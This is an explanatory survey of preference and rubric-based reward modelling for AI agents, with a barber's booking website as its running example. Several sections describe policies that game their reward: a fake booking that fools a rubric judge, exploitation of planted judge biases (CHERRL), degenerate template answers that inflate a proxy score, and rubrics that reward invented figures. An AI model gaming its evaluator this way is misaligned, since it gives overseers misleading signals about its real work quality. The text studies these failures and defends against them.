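Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine a reward function with the correct best policies, whereas comparisons based on partial return may not. In one of their counterexamples, tasks can end at different times. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. But changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 makes an agent avoid the goal forever instead of hurrying to it. A website job also ends when the agent decides to hand over the work, so a reward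 model fitted on the assumption that people compare partial returns might favour an agent that never finishes.

The choice of model matters less when people compare complete jobs. If two trajectories start from the same request, run to the end and involve no chance, the two formulas give identical predictions, because V*(start) is the same for both and nothing remains to be gained afterwards. Comparing whole trajectories or finished results therefore avoids an ambiguity that arises when comparing segments.

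### How people actually choose, and whether to train them

Knox and colleagues used a delivery game to test which model describes people better. A van on a 10-by-10 grid loses a small amount on most moves, earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, learned these values as dollar amounts and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After excluding people who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

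The average loss, computed like the reward-model loss in the first section, was 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each option a 50% chance. These losses mean that the partial-return model typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. Regret describes people's choices better, but both models leave most of the variation in those choices unexplained.

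When the researchers trained agents on these choices, the regret model reached near-optimal play more often than the partial-return model with small datasets, and both models always reached it with large ones. These results include a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers collected only to improve the partial-return model's results. Without that batch, the partial-return model produced agents that did worse than random movement.

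Everyone in this study knew the true rewards, and the game made bad moves easy to recognise. The regret model assumes that judges can tell good decisions from poor ones, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption holds less well when judges have less expertise. A programmer might notice that an agent has chosen the wrong database, but the barber would probably judge only whether the preview looks better than the last one.

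A developer can try to influence people to choose as a preference model predicts, rather than search for a model that fits how they already choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with the same delivery game. Some participants saw each route's partial return or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of the two quantities, and for a third group only the wording of the question changed. The table lists the cases in which people's choices moved significantly towards the intended model.

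| Change to the labelling | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity beside each route | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then use another | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | Yes, slightly | No |

The first experiment had about 40 people per group, and the others had nine or ten. Developers can't display the quantity in real work, because computing it requires the reward function they are trying to learn. Regret training probably failed to carry over to a new game because it tired people out. Participants trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return. They also had less room to improve, since untrained people already chose roughly according to regret.

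Closer agreement with a preference model did not always produce a better agent. People trained in partial return followed that model closely, but their choices led to worse reward functions than untrained people's choices did in the same game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's failure to determine the right reward, a weakness Knox and colleagues had proved.

A developer who trains people to answer in a certain way may record the training instead of the preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their interventions change how people express their preferences, not what they want. This is plausible in their studies, because participants were given a fixed set of rewards and their own tastes were not involved. Nobody could check this for a barber's idea of a trustworthy page. One intervention also had an unexpected effect in a version of the game with random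 tunnels. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to direct people towards a third model, based on expected outcomes, but it moved them significantly towards the regret model.

The way a question is asked always affects the answer. The scores in *Peering Through Preferences* changed when only the format changed, and a person asked "which do you prefer?" has to decide whether that means the better outcome or the better decision. Telling people which of the two to judge seems reasonable. Training them to calculate a statistic is harder to defend when nobody knows the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking for both kinds of judgement, since judging outcomes can establish that winning a lottery is better than losing, and judging decisions can establish that buying the ticket was a mistake.

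### An agent that uses the website before judging it

Comparing finished results avoids most of these problems of interpretation, but it requires trying them out. Automated judges usually read only the code, sometimes with a screenshot, so they can miss a button that does nothing. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used a computer-use agent, a model that controls a mouse and keyboard, to operate each of two applications before a judge compared them.

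Their data came from Arena, a service where people send a request to two unnamed models and vote for the better website. The researchers kept 6,858 comparisons in which both websites ran and the user had spent one to ten minutes trying them. The computer-use agent took up to 30 actions on each website, such as clicking a button or filling in a box. The judge received the request, the code, the screenshots and the agent's actions and reasoning, and predicted the person's vote.

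With Google's Gemini 3 Flash as an off-the-shelf judge, agreement with people rose from 65.6% with code alone to 67.6% with a screenshot and 69.1% with interaction. A reward model that Chi and colleagues trained on 20,160 earlier votes reached 70.8%, one to two percentage points above similar models given only code. But OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna did no better with interaction than without it, perhaps because it reads code well and uses images poorly.

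The quality of the interaction mattered too. Chi and colleagues compared three ways of operating a website:

- An iterative agent looks at the screen after every action and then chooses the next. This gave the best results in every test but needs a model call at each step.
- A one-shot agent plans all its actions from the first screen. It needs only one call but can't react to surprises.
- A simple program clicks and types at random among the controls it can find. It costs almost nothing and still brought some of the benefit, except in games, which have few obvious buttons.

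A reward model trained on recordings of random clicking improved in almost every category when it later received recordings from the iterative agent. Switching the other way, from the agent's recordings to random clicking, made results worse. A developer could therefore save money on training data and spend it on careful interaction for the judgements that matter.

The researchers also tested whether playing a game reveals specific faults, using requirements taken from users' complaints and checked by people. A judge that only read the code recognised 63.0% of the broken requirements, and one that played the game recognised 71.1%. Both recognised just over 90% of the working ones. When a weaker model checked its own repairs by playing the game, it fixed 75.5% of the broken requirements within five attempts, compared with 55.4% when it only read the code.

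The method also worked as a training signal. Chi and colleagues trained a small model to build websites, using a reward model whose only input was interactions generated by the random clicker. 88.5% of its websites built successfully, compared with 81.3% for training against a code-only reward model, and its code was 35.7% shorter. The voting data contained no failed websites, so neither reward model had been trained on any, and the researchers had to add a separate penalty for failures. This is another case of the coverage problem, which the developers caused here by cleaning their data.

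On the barber's website, a judge of this kind would find a dead "Book" button, but it might miss that two customers can book the same appointment unless it tested for that. It sees only the website, so it cannot tell whether the agent asked a useful question or put the appointment list at risk. Its agreement rate is about 70%, compared with 50% by chance, so it is a useful addition to human judgement but a poor replacement for it.

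### From one verdict to many steps

Judging a whole task doesn't show which steps contributed to the result. This is the credit assignment problem, and the most common solution is to give every step the same credit. For example, in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, the policy attempts a task several times. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average and uses the result to credit every step in that attempt equally.

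*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a version for agents that weights each attempt by its number of turns. Suppose one attempt succeeds after 40 turns and earns 1, while another fails after 10 turns and earns 0. The average over the 50 turns is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Every piece of text in the successful attempt gets a credit of (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = 0.5, and every piece in the failed one gets −2. If the successful agent chose the wrong database in turn 3 and corrected the choice in turn 20, training reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correction. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) calls this kind of credit "temporally flat" and adds credit based on users' reactions, which a later section covers.

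Lang and colleagues showed in 2024 how to assign credit to individual steps using comparisons of whole conversations. At each point in a conversation, their method estimates the probability that the finished conversation will be preferred to one that a comparison policy produces from the beginning. Suppose the barber's agent has a 50% chance of producing the preferred website, and asking about accounts raises this to 60%. The question then gets a credit of 0.10, even if the person who compared the websites never saw it. A second network learns these probabilities from many completed conversations, and the full method also subtracts a KL penalty.

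The policy trains against itself and moves towards a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The method doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it can handle circular preferences.

In their main experiment, one language model played a teacher and another played a student with a preferred way of learning. Gemini Ultra, a larger model, compared the conversations in place of people. With models of 3 billion parameters, ordinary RLHF on whole conversations beat single-turn RLHF 82% of the time, and the new method beat single-turn RLHF 95% of the time. A stronger version of single-turn training, which played out both options to the end before comparing them, also lost to the whole-conversation methods. Lang and colleagues suggest that this version's estimates became outdated as the policy changed. These results are weak evidence about human judges,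 who may find long conversations harder to compare than Gemini Ultra does.

In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) develop the idea further by treating the conversation as a game in which each policy is optimized to win across all steps, not just at the end. They prove that one version of their algorithm needs a number of updates proportional to 1/ε to come within ε of the equilibrium, so halving the error takes about twice as many updates.

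Other researchers adapted DPO. The simplest adaptation adds up the log-probability changes over all the turns of each trajectory:

−log σ( Σ β log(π/π₀) over the preferred run − Σ β log(π/π₀) over the rejected run )

*SDPO* (2025) points out that researchers introduced this formula without a rigorous proof, and compares matching segments instead. The two losses are the same when both runs have the same number of turns. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) finds the training stable but the supervision too coarse for long tasks.

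A finer alternative is to compare single steps by having the agent finish the task several times from each one and counting the successes. These counts are noisy when there are few attempts. If a good step raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, five attempts from each option give a difference with a standard error of about 31 percentage points, three times the effect. Gao and colleagues therefore compare groups of actions, which spreads the same number of attempts over fewer decisions. If a 40-step task has eight groups, each can have 25 attempts instead of five, and the standard error falls to 14 points. Their method combines these comparisons with whole-trajectory and single-step ones, and starts with short groups that differ clearly in quality. They report better results than earlier methods on three agent benchmarks.

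Comparing individual turns instead of whole conversations can make an agent worse if the labels are poor. *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent* (2025) compares several methods on 500 simulated tasks. Whole-trajectory methods sampled 1,000 conversations and helped a little. Methods that branched at individual turns sampled 2,500 and made the agent worse than before training, probably because of noise. The paper's own turn-level method, based on whether each reply met the user's expectations, needed only 500 and did best. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, lists a source of turn-level credit that takes fewer resources, in which a language model judges each turn directly. Such a judge has the same difficulty as a human rater if it can't see how the task ended.

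### Comparing runs with the same test result

Software agents often have tests to check their work, but a test doesn't rank the attempts that pass or the attempts that fail. Under GRPO, when every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same reward and the agent learns nothing from them. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address this problem with a method they call behavioural self-rewarding, in which the model being trained compares its own attempts.

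The model only compares attempts at the same task with the same test result. It is given the commands, their output and a correct solution that was unavailable during the attempts, but not the agent's private reasoning. Among failed attempts, it chooses the one that made more progress. Among successful ones, it favours targeted changes, little wasted work and proper checking. It also marks each preference as slight, clear or strong.

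A Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into scores, which become a small bonus or penalty. In the main experiment, failed attempts could gain or lose at most 0.15, while a successful attempt always earned 1, so a failure could never earn more than a success.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 31.0% to 33.2%. Random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9%, so the improvement came from the comparisons. A 32-billion-parameter model improved only from 34.4% to 35.5%, which is within the variation between test runs.

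Comparing failed attempts alone worked best. Comparing only successful attempts brought the smaller model to 32.0%, and comparing both kinds brought it to 33.1%. But Wu and colleagues measured the share of tests passed, not whether the agent's successful work became tidier or easier to maintain. Improving successful work may be the more important use of comparisons for the barber, because many versions of the website will pass the test for double bookings, and comparisons between them provide the remaining information about quality. However, such a job has no correct solution to show the judge, so the results may not carry over.

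### Recording the reason for a choice

A person who has just compared two websites usually knows why one is better. They might reject a site because it could lose appointments, or because the other has nicer colours. These reasons are very different, but a standard preference dataset records the same label for both.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) adjust the training label according to the reason for each preference. People compared short drives from a racing game and noted whether either was unsafe, for example because the car left the road. With typical settings, a preference for safety reasons gets a label of 1 and any other preference gets 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.75 is fitted best when the two scores differ by about 1.1. No finite difference fits a label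 of 1 exactly, so training keeps widening the gap. Safety therefore counts as more than a slight advantage in the reward model.

In tests with real users, these labels made the car safer in the respects that people had named, though sometimes slower or less safe in another respect. People also drove and judged the car entirely inside a learned simulator. This partly solves the problem that feedback normally comes only after harm has occurred, but the simulator has to be accurate in dangerous situations.

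Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the ordinary preference label and also train the reward model to predict the person's reasons for the choice. A person compared pairs of robot routes 350 times and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". One output of the model predicts the choice and another predicts the reasons, so the shared part of the network has to represent the features the person named. In a small navigation simulator, adding the learned reward to the robot's existing one raised its success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reasons rather than the choices.

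Reasons could be especially useful for long tasks because they narrow down which steps deserve credit. If the barber chooses a website "because customers don't need an account", a developer can look for the steps that dealt with accounts instead of rewarding all 40. But people can only tick the reasons on the list, and they may not know their real ones. A barber who finds a page untrustworthy might blame the colours when the cause is a missing address.

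## Turning preferences into written criteria

Suppose a barber compares two websites built by an AI agent and rejects one because customers would have to create an account. The developer learns more from this reason than from the choice alone, because the reason also applies to next month's version of the page and probably to a page the agent builds for a dentist. The developer can write the reason down as a rule and ask a language model to check new work against it.

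Written rules might extend to tasks that stored comparisons do not cover. A reward model trained only on comparisons has to infer from many pairs which feature mattered, and it learns that feature in the form it took in those pairs. A written rule names the feature directly. A model given a rule about forced sign-ups can use what it learned about accounts and customers from its training text to look for one on a page unlike any that annotators compared. It can still misread an unfamiliar page, and somebody has to think of the right rules for each new task.

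A list of such rules is called a rubric, a term from education. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a rubric's criteria as explicit, organised, separate from one another and independently checkable. A criterion can be a yes-or-no question ("Can a customer book without an account?") or a request to grade one quality ("How trustworthy does the page look, from 1 to 5?").

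### From a checklist to a policy update

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions.

Ideally, experts write the criteria. Physicians wrote them for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations. Experts are expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues gave each question and a reference answer to one of two OpenAI models. The model wrote at least seven criteria per question and labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, one essential criterion was that the answer recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. An optional one was that it explain what the patient's blood values mean.

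A judge model then reads an answer and marks each criterion c as met (1) or not met (0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

r = Σ w·c / Σ w

The weights w were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. A pitfall criterion describes a likely mistake, and an answer earns the points by avoiding that mistake. Gunjal and colleagues also tried an implicit version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose the weights.

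Finally, the policy writes 16 answers to each question, and GRPO, the algorithm from the previous section, uses their rewards to update the policy. A verifiable reward is the special case in which the rubric has one criterion and a program can check it.

### Five criteria for the booking website

Here is a rubric for the barber's page, with the same weights. The last three columns show a judge's marks for three websites.

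| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop receives and keeps every booking (essential) | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two customers cannot book the same barber at the same hour (essential) | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A customer can choose a barber (important) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The page avoids asking for an account (pitfall) | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A message confirms the barber, day and hour (optional) | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
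| **Reward** | | **0.77** | **0.92** | **1.00** |

Website A works but requires an account, and website B works but shows no confirmation. A's reward is 3.0/3.9 and B's is 3.6/3.9, and the barber would probably also prefer B.

Website C can fool the judge with a fake booking. It displays "Booking confirmed" and greys out the hour, but it stores this information only in the customer's browser, so the shop never receives the booking and the next customer can take the same hour. A judge that skims the code or looks at a screenshot marks all five criteria as met, but the correct score is 1.9/3.9, or 0.49. If these three websites form a GRPO group, the judge's scores give them advantages of −1.34, 0.27 and 1.07, so training reinforces the fake website four times as strongly as the honest one.

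A judge that used the page from two browsers, as in the interactive judging described in the previous section, would catch the flaw in website C. It would not catch a website that meets all five criteria but offers only one appointment a day, because none of them requires more, so the developer would need to add a sixth.

The weighted average also lets minor strengths offset a fatal flaw. A page that allows double bookings but is otherwise perfect scores 2.9/3.9, or 0.74, almost as much as website A. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, reduce this problem with gates. An application scores 0 if its format or code is invalid and 0.1 if it fails to run. Otherwise, it receives a rubric score between 0.2 and 1. A developer could add another gate that checks for double bookings.

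Jin and colleagues also use the rubric for credit assignment. When an application fails a criterion, their judge identifies the code that probably caused the failure. If the application scored below its group's average, that code counts three times as much in the update. On MiniAppBench, a benchmark of small interactive applications, the full method raised the pass rate by 14.4 percentage points, to 41.25%. But the judge infers the application's behaviour from the code, so it might still miss a trick like website C's.

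### Gains over overall ratings

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with direct ratings, in which the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 without any criteria. The best rubric method achieved relative gains over direct ratings of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

A smaller experiment helps to explain the gain. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

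| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating beside a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about eight points, and the two together added twelve. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the expert knowledge a rubric contains. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for individual questions. The weights mattered little, since removing the category labels in a separate test changed the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

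GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing on HealthBench, so part of the 31% may reflect a policy that learned to score well with this judge. GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice questions have known answers, so the 7% there is better evidence that the answers improved. The experiments covered single replies in medicine and science, and Gunjal and colleagues leave agents and tool use to later work.

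### Judges that write before they score

The reward model in the first section outputs only a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment of the outputs before giving a verdict. Writing the assessment can help the model reason, and a developer can read it to see why an output won. Developers usually train such a model with reinforcement learning on stored comparisons, rewarding it when its verdict matches the human one.

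This reward does not ensure that the assessment is sound. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge choosing between two replies can be right half the time by guessing, whereas a correct final answer in mathematics is strong evidence of correct working because so many wrong answers are possible. They compared several models' critiques with ones people had written for the same pairs, and found that typically 20% to 30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. The figure was 26% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for one small open model. In one case, the judge correctly preferred one of two accounts of the French Revolution but praised its structure, while the person had objected to historical errors in the other account.

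The figures may understate the quality of some of these critiques, because two people can prefer the same reply for different good reasons. But the reasons matter when the task changes, because a judge that rewards structure will choose the better-organised reply even when it is the one with errors.

To correct this, Wang and colleagues give the reward model 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a correct one, plus a bonus if the main points of its critique also match the person's. Reward models trained this way predicted human choices better than those trained on verdicts alone. Human critiques are scarce, so another model learns to predict the bonus when there is no human critique to compare against. On 49 examples that the researchers had labelled, GPT-5-mini was right 86% of the time when it compared the critique with a person's main points, but only 49% of the time when asked directly whether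 the critique was sound.

Other work from 2026 also checks the reasons behind a model's verdicts. In *R-Align* (2026), a second judge marks a correct verdict as wrong if its reasons conflict with the expert's. In case studies from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), critiques got worse when training covered only verdicts and improved when it also covered reasons. *Judging the Justification* (2026) uses no human explanations. It checks whether each critique is valid and supports its verdict, then teaches the model to prefer the better of two critiques that reach the same correct verdict.

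### A judge that looks things up

A sound critique also needs facts. A judge cannot assess a long research report from memory if the report cites papers the judge has never seen. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, built a reward model that is itself an agent. Given a question and two long answers, it calls search tools, reads the results, decides whether to search again, and picks the better answer.

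During training, the model receives a reward for choosing correctly. It receives an additional reward for suitable tool calls only if its choice is correct, so searching alone earns no reward.

Few datasets contain comparisons of long answers, so Hu and colleagues created 27,000 pairs without human labels. They had a language model write a question about a document and then answer it twice, once with the document and once without. They treated the answer written with the document as the better one.

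On test pairs made the same way, the 7-billion-parameter model chose correctly 91.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1, the best general-purpose model with search tools, reached 63.2% with them and 58.3% without. Another reward model, trained on the same 27,000 pairs but unable to search, reached 68.0%. The training data and the tools therefore both mattered, and most of the gain came from combining them.

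The model's advantage was much smaller on two established benchmarks with other kinds of comparison, where it averaged 78.5%, against 78.1% for a rival model trained on 420,000 examples. Its 91% score is evidence that it can recognise which answer had access to the source, which is a narrower skill than judging research. The answers were also only about 600 tokens (word pieces) long, far shorter than the record of a 40-step coding job. With different tools, the approach would suit the barber's website, because a judge could make a booking and then query the database to see whether it arrived.

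### Planting a bias in the judge

Better judges still have weaknesses, and training searches for them. In ordinary training, researchers cannot see the true quality of an answer or tell which of a judge's many biases the policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a testbed called CHERRL, in which they plant a known bias. One judge scores each answer against the rubric as usual. A second judge looks only for a particular feature, and the answer gets a bonus of 0.5 if it has that feature:

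training reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × (feature present)

The planted biases favored certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a particular format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each bias in two settings, general instructions and health questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias while the ordinary score stalled or fell. Performance also suffered on separate tests. The model's HealthBench score started at 42.8 and rose to 47.4 after training without a planted bias, but fell to 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias.

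The exploitation began at widely different points in training. On health questions, it began at step 68 for blessings and step 460 for self-praise. Wang and colleagues relate this difference to how often such answers succeeded in the first 60 steps. Answers with blessings succeeded about as often as other answers, so ordinary training did not discourage them, while answers with self-praise succeeded less often, so ordinary training discouraged them at first. The pattern held across all six runs, which is a small sample. It suggests that a short trial can miss a weakness that appears in a longer run.

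As a remedy, the researchers built an agent that reads training logs to find where exploitation begins. Without seeing the bonus, it compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often it occurs and narrows down the starting step. With the best underlying model, the agent found the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average and by 82 in one run. Monitors that read one step at a time missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. The agent only detects the problem, so developers still have to correct the reward.

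### A cheap judge and a better one

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured a failure similar to the one in CHERRL, but without adding artificial biases. They trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, this proxy judge and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. The gold judge costs 20 times as much, which is too expensive for grading every answer in training.

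On medicine, both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the gold score had fallen while the proxy score, used as the reward, had climbed to 72%, widening the gap between them from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

The gold judge also makes mistakes, but Yang and colleagues point out that a judge that is always too generous by the same amount cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. The late answers support their reading, since they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on science every one ran to the length limit. Generic criteria such as "well-organized" appear in many rubrics, so a template that satisfies one of them earns points on thousands of questions.

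Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to a question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, but no single trick raises the score every time. Leaving out half the criteria raised the average gold score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. Leaving out 60% made the medical result slightly worse than using the full rubric. An existing method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most also did slightly worse than the full rubric on medicine, scoring 27.0%.

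Leaving out criteria at random works less well when some of them are near-duplicates. If three criteria all reward tidy headings and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which further improved the gold score at every model size.

Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. On science the policy still lost 16 points after its peak, and on medicine the peak rose only from 31.2% to 31.5%. A developer who can occasionally check the policy with a better judge could get much of the same benefit by keeping the best version.

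Another remedy changes the rubric during training. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, start with one criterion and add another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones split the rest equally. A frozen copy of the starting model compares pairs of outputs on each criterion, and an output's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. After the model was trained on creative writing, people preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. In an automated comparison, it won 73.9% of the time, while a model trained on a fixed rubric won 57.5%. The method changes both when criteria are introduced and how outputs are judged, so these figures don't show how much each change contributed.

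### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

Dropout and changing criteria help against a judge that misapplies a rubric or tricks that satisfy it with little effort, but not against a rubric that rewards the wrong thing. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this with 169 tasks that have no honest answer of the kind requested. Each consists of a few documents and a question that presses for a firm conclusion the documents do not support. A hidden certificate lists the claims an honest answer may and may not contain. The benchmark also includes 48 similar but answerable questions to detect rubrics that reward refusal too readily.

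One task requires a single percentage for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials of preventing infection and only very weak evidence on hospital patients. A model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant the drug had no effect. An answer that stated this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents give no such probability scored 36.

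For each rubric, Qin and colleagues had a strong model write an answer designed to score highly. They counted the rubric as exploited if this answer broke the certificate but scored at least as well as the honest answer. Across eleven rubric-writing models, the exploitation rate ranged from 8% to 26% on 150 tasks. It ranged from 36% to 98% on 45 harder tasks, but the researchers had chosen those tasks because earlier rubrics failed on them.

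Similarly, the barbershop owner might ask exactly how many extra bookings the new page will bring each month when the agent has no visitor data. A rubric with points for "gives a specific number" and "avoids hedging" would favour an invented figure.

Adding safety guidance to the rubric writer's instructions did not close the gap. Rubrics based on the certificates were exploited in none of the 45 hard tasks, so the failure is not inherent in rubrics, but this approach requires someone to work out in advance what the evidence can support. The measured exploitation rates are also uncertain because they depend on which model configuration checks answers against the certificates. Three configurations gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67% for the same rubrics, answers and scores.

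### The case for keeping comparisons

A rubric can reward only what its author thought to write down. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue that preference models remain valuable because people's choices also reflect qualities they cannot list, as in counselling and creative writing. They cite evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly when rating language-model replies, even with a shared rubric. The barber likewise struggles to explain why one page looks trustworthy and another doesn't.

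They keep an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model as the measure of quality and use written criteria only for faults:

training reward = preference score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs with their scores and looks for a questionable habit that the reward model seems to favour. It may then add one penalty describing that habit to a list. A smaller model checks every new output against the list, and a penalty is removed once no output triggers it.

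The habits were often harmless in a single reply. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The penalties raised the late-training score on MindEval, a benchmark of counselling conversations, from 3.39 to 3.84, and on a creative-writing benchmark from 56.0 to 60.8. Peak scores also rose, from 3.69 to 3.92 on MindEval and from 58.9 to 62.1 on creative writing, so stopping ordinary training at its peak would not have matched the method. Retraining the reward model on the habits the method had found did not prevent further exploitation.

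The experiments compare a preference model with and without penalties, but they do not test it against a rubric. They therefore support combining the two kinds of signal without establishing that comparisons capture anything a good rubric would miss. They also suggest that it is efficient to learn good qualities from comparisons and write penalties for bad habits as they appear, because describing an observed bad habit is easier than listing every good quality in advance.

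### Several dimensions instead of one score

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) also learn from comparisons in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, but they attribute much of the exploitation to using a single score. If one number combines accuracy, tone and length, a policy can raise it by improving whichever quality affects it most and neglecting the others.

Their preference model represents each reply as an arrow in each of several planes. In one plane, if A's arrow ends at (a₁, a₂) and B's at (b₁, b₂), then

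score of A against B = a₂b₁ − a₁b₂

This allows circular preferences. If the arrows for A, B and C each have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of 0.87. The planes come from the comparison data, and nobody has to name the quality each one captures.

For each plane, the method averages a reply's scores against the other replies in its group. It then rescales the averages so that each plane has the same spread, and adds them up. Suppose four booking pages score 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 on appearance, and −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03 on reliability. Simple addition ranks the best-looking and least reliable page first, with 0.27. After rescaling, that page scores 1.34 on appearance and −1.34 on reliability, which cancel if both planes have equal weight. However, rescaling can also inflate a difference that is only noise.

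The method also tracks how much of the variation among replies falls in each plane. If one plane begins to dominate compared with the start of training, the method reduces that plane's weight and increases the KL penalty.

Umer and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's replies with reference replies. With three planes, the model won 56.5% of comparisons after a correction for length, up from 44.2% with one plane. Training with GRPO and an ordinary reward model gave 41.9%. The monitor's contribution grew from 3.7 points after three passes through the data to 8.7 after five.

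These results come from one starting model, one set of comparisons and automated judges. If the original annotators never compared pages on a quality such as reliability, no plane will represent it. A plane is also harder for a developer to inspect than a sentence, so the method protects against imbalance but doesn't show the barber what the agent is aiming for.

### When to write criteria and when to compare

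A rubric is the better choice when people can name the faults that matter, such as lost appointments, double bookings and forced account creation, and a judge can find evidence of them. It is also practical for a new kind of task, where an expert can describe a good result but nobody has compared outputs yet. When a criterion depends on outside facts, the judge needs tools to check them, and the rubric has to give credit for saying that the evidence is insufficient.

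Comparisons are better when people recognise quality more reliably than they can describe it, as with the look of a page or the tone of a reminder to a customer who missed an appointment. The comparisons must include enough examples close to the new task. Scoring several dimensions is worth the extra complexity if training runs long enough for one quality to improve at the expense of the others. Evolving penalties suit habits that a language model can spot and describe.

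For the booking website, the developer could reject any page that fails either of the two essential criteria, then use a preference model to rank the rest. The developer would turn the barber's remark about accounts into a written criterion and keep using comparisons to judge the choice of colours.

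## Carrying preferences to tasks nobody has rated

Once the booking page is running, the barber asks the agent to recover ten years of appointments from an old spreadsheet. The developer has no comparisons of such work, and the criteria for the booking page do not cover it. A rule against double bookings doesn't help the agent decide whether to guess a missing surname or leave it blank. The developer could collect comparisons for this task, but agents receive too many kinds of request for people to rate each kind in advance, so something from the rated tasks has to carry over.

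Researchers have tried carrying over four different things, and each depends on its own assumption.

| What carries over | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A shared way of representing tasks | The new task calls for qualities that the old ones also involved |
| Features of good work, weighted for each person | The person gives those features similar weight in the new task |
| Help for the person who judges | Judging the work is easier than doing it |
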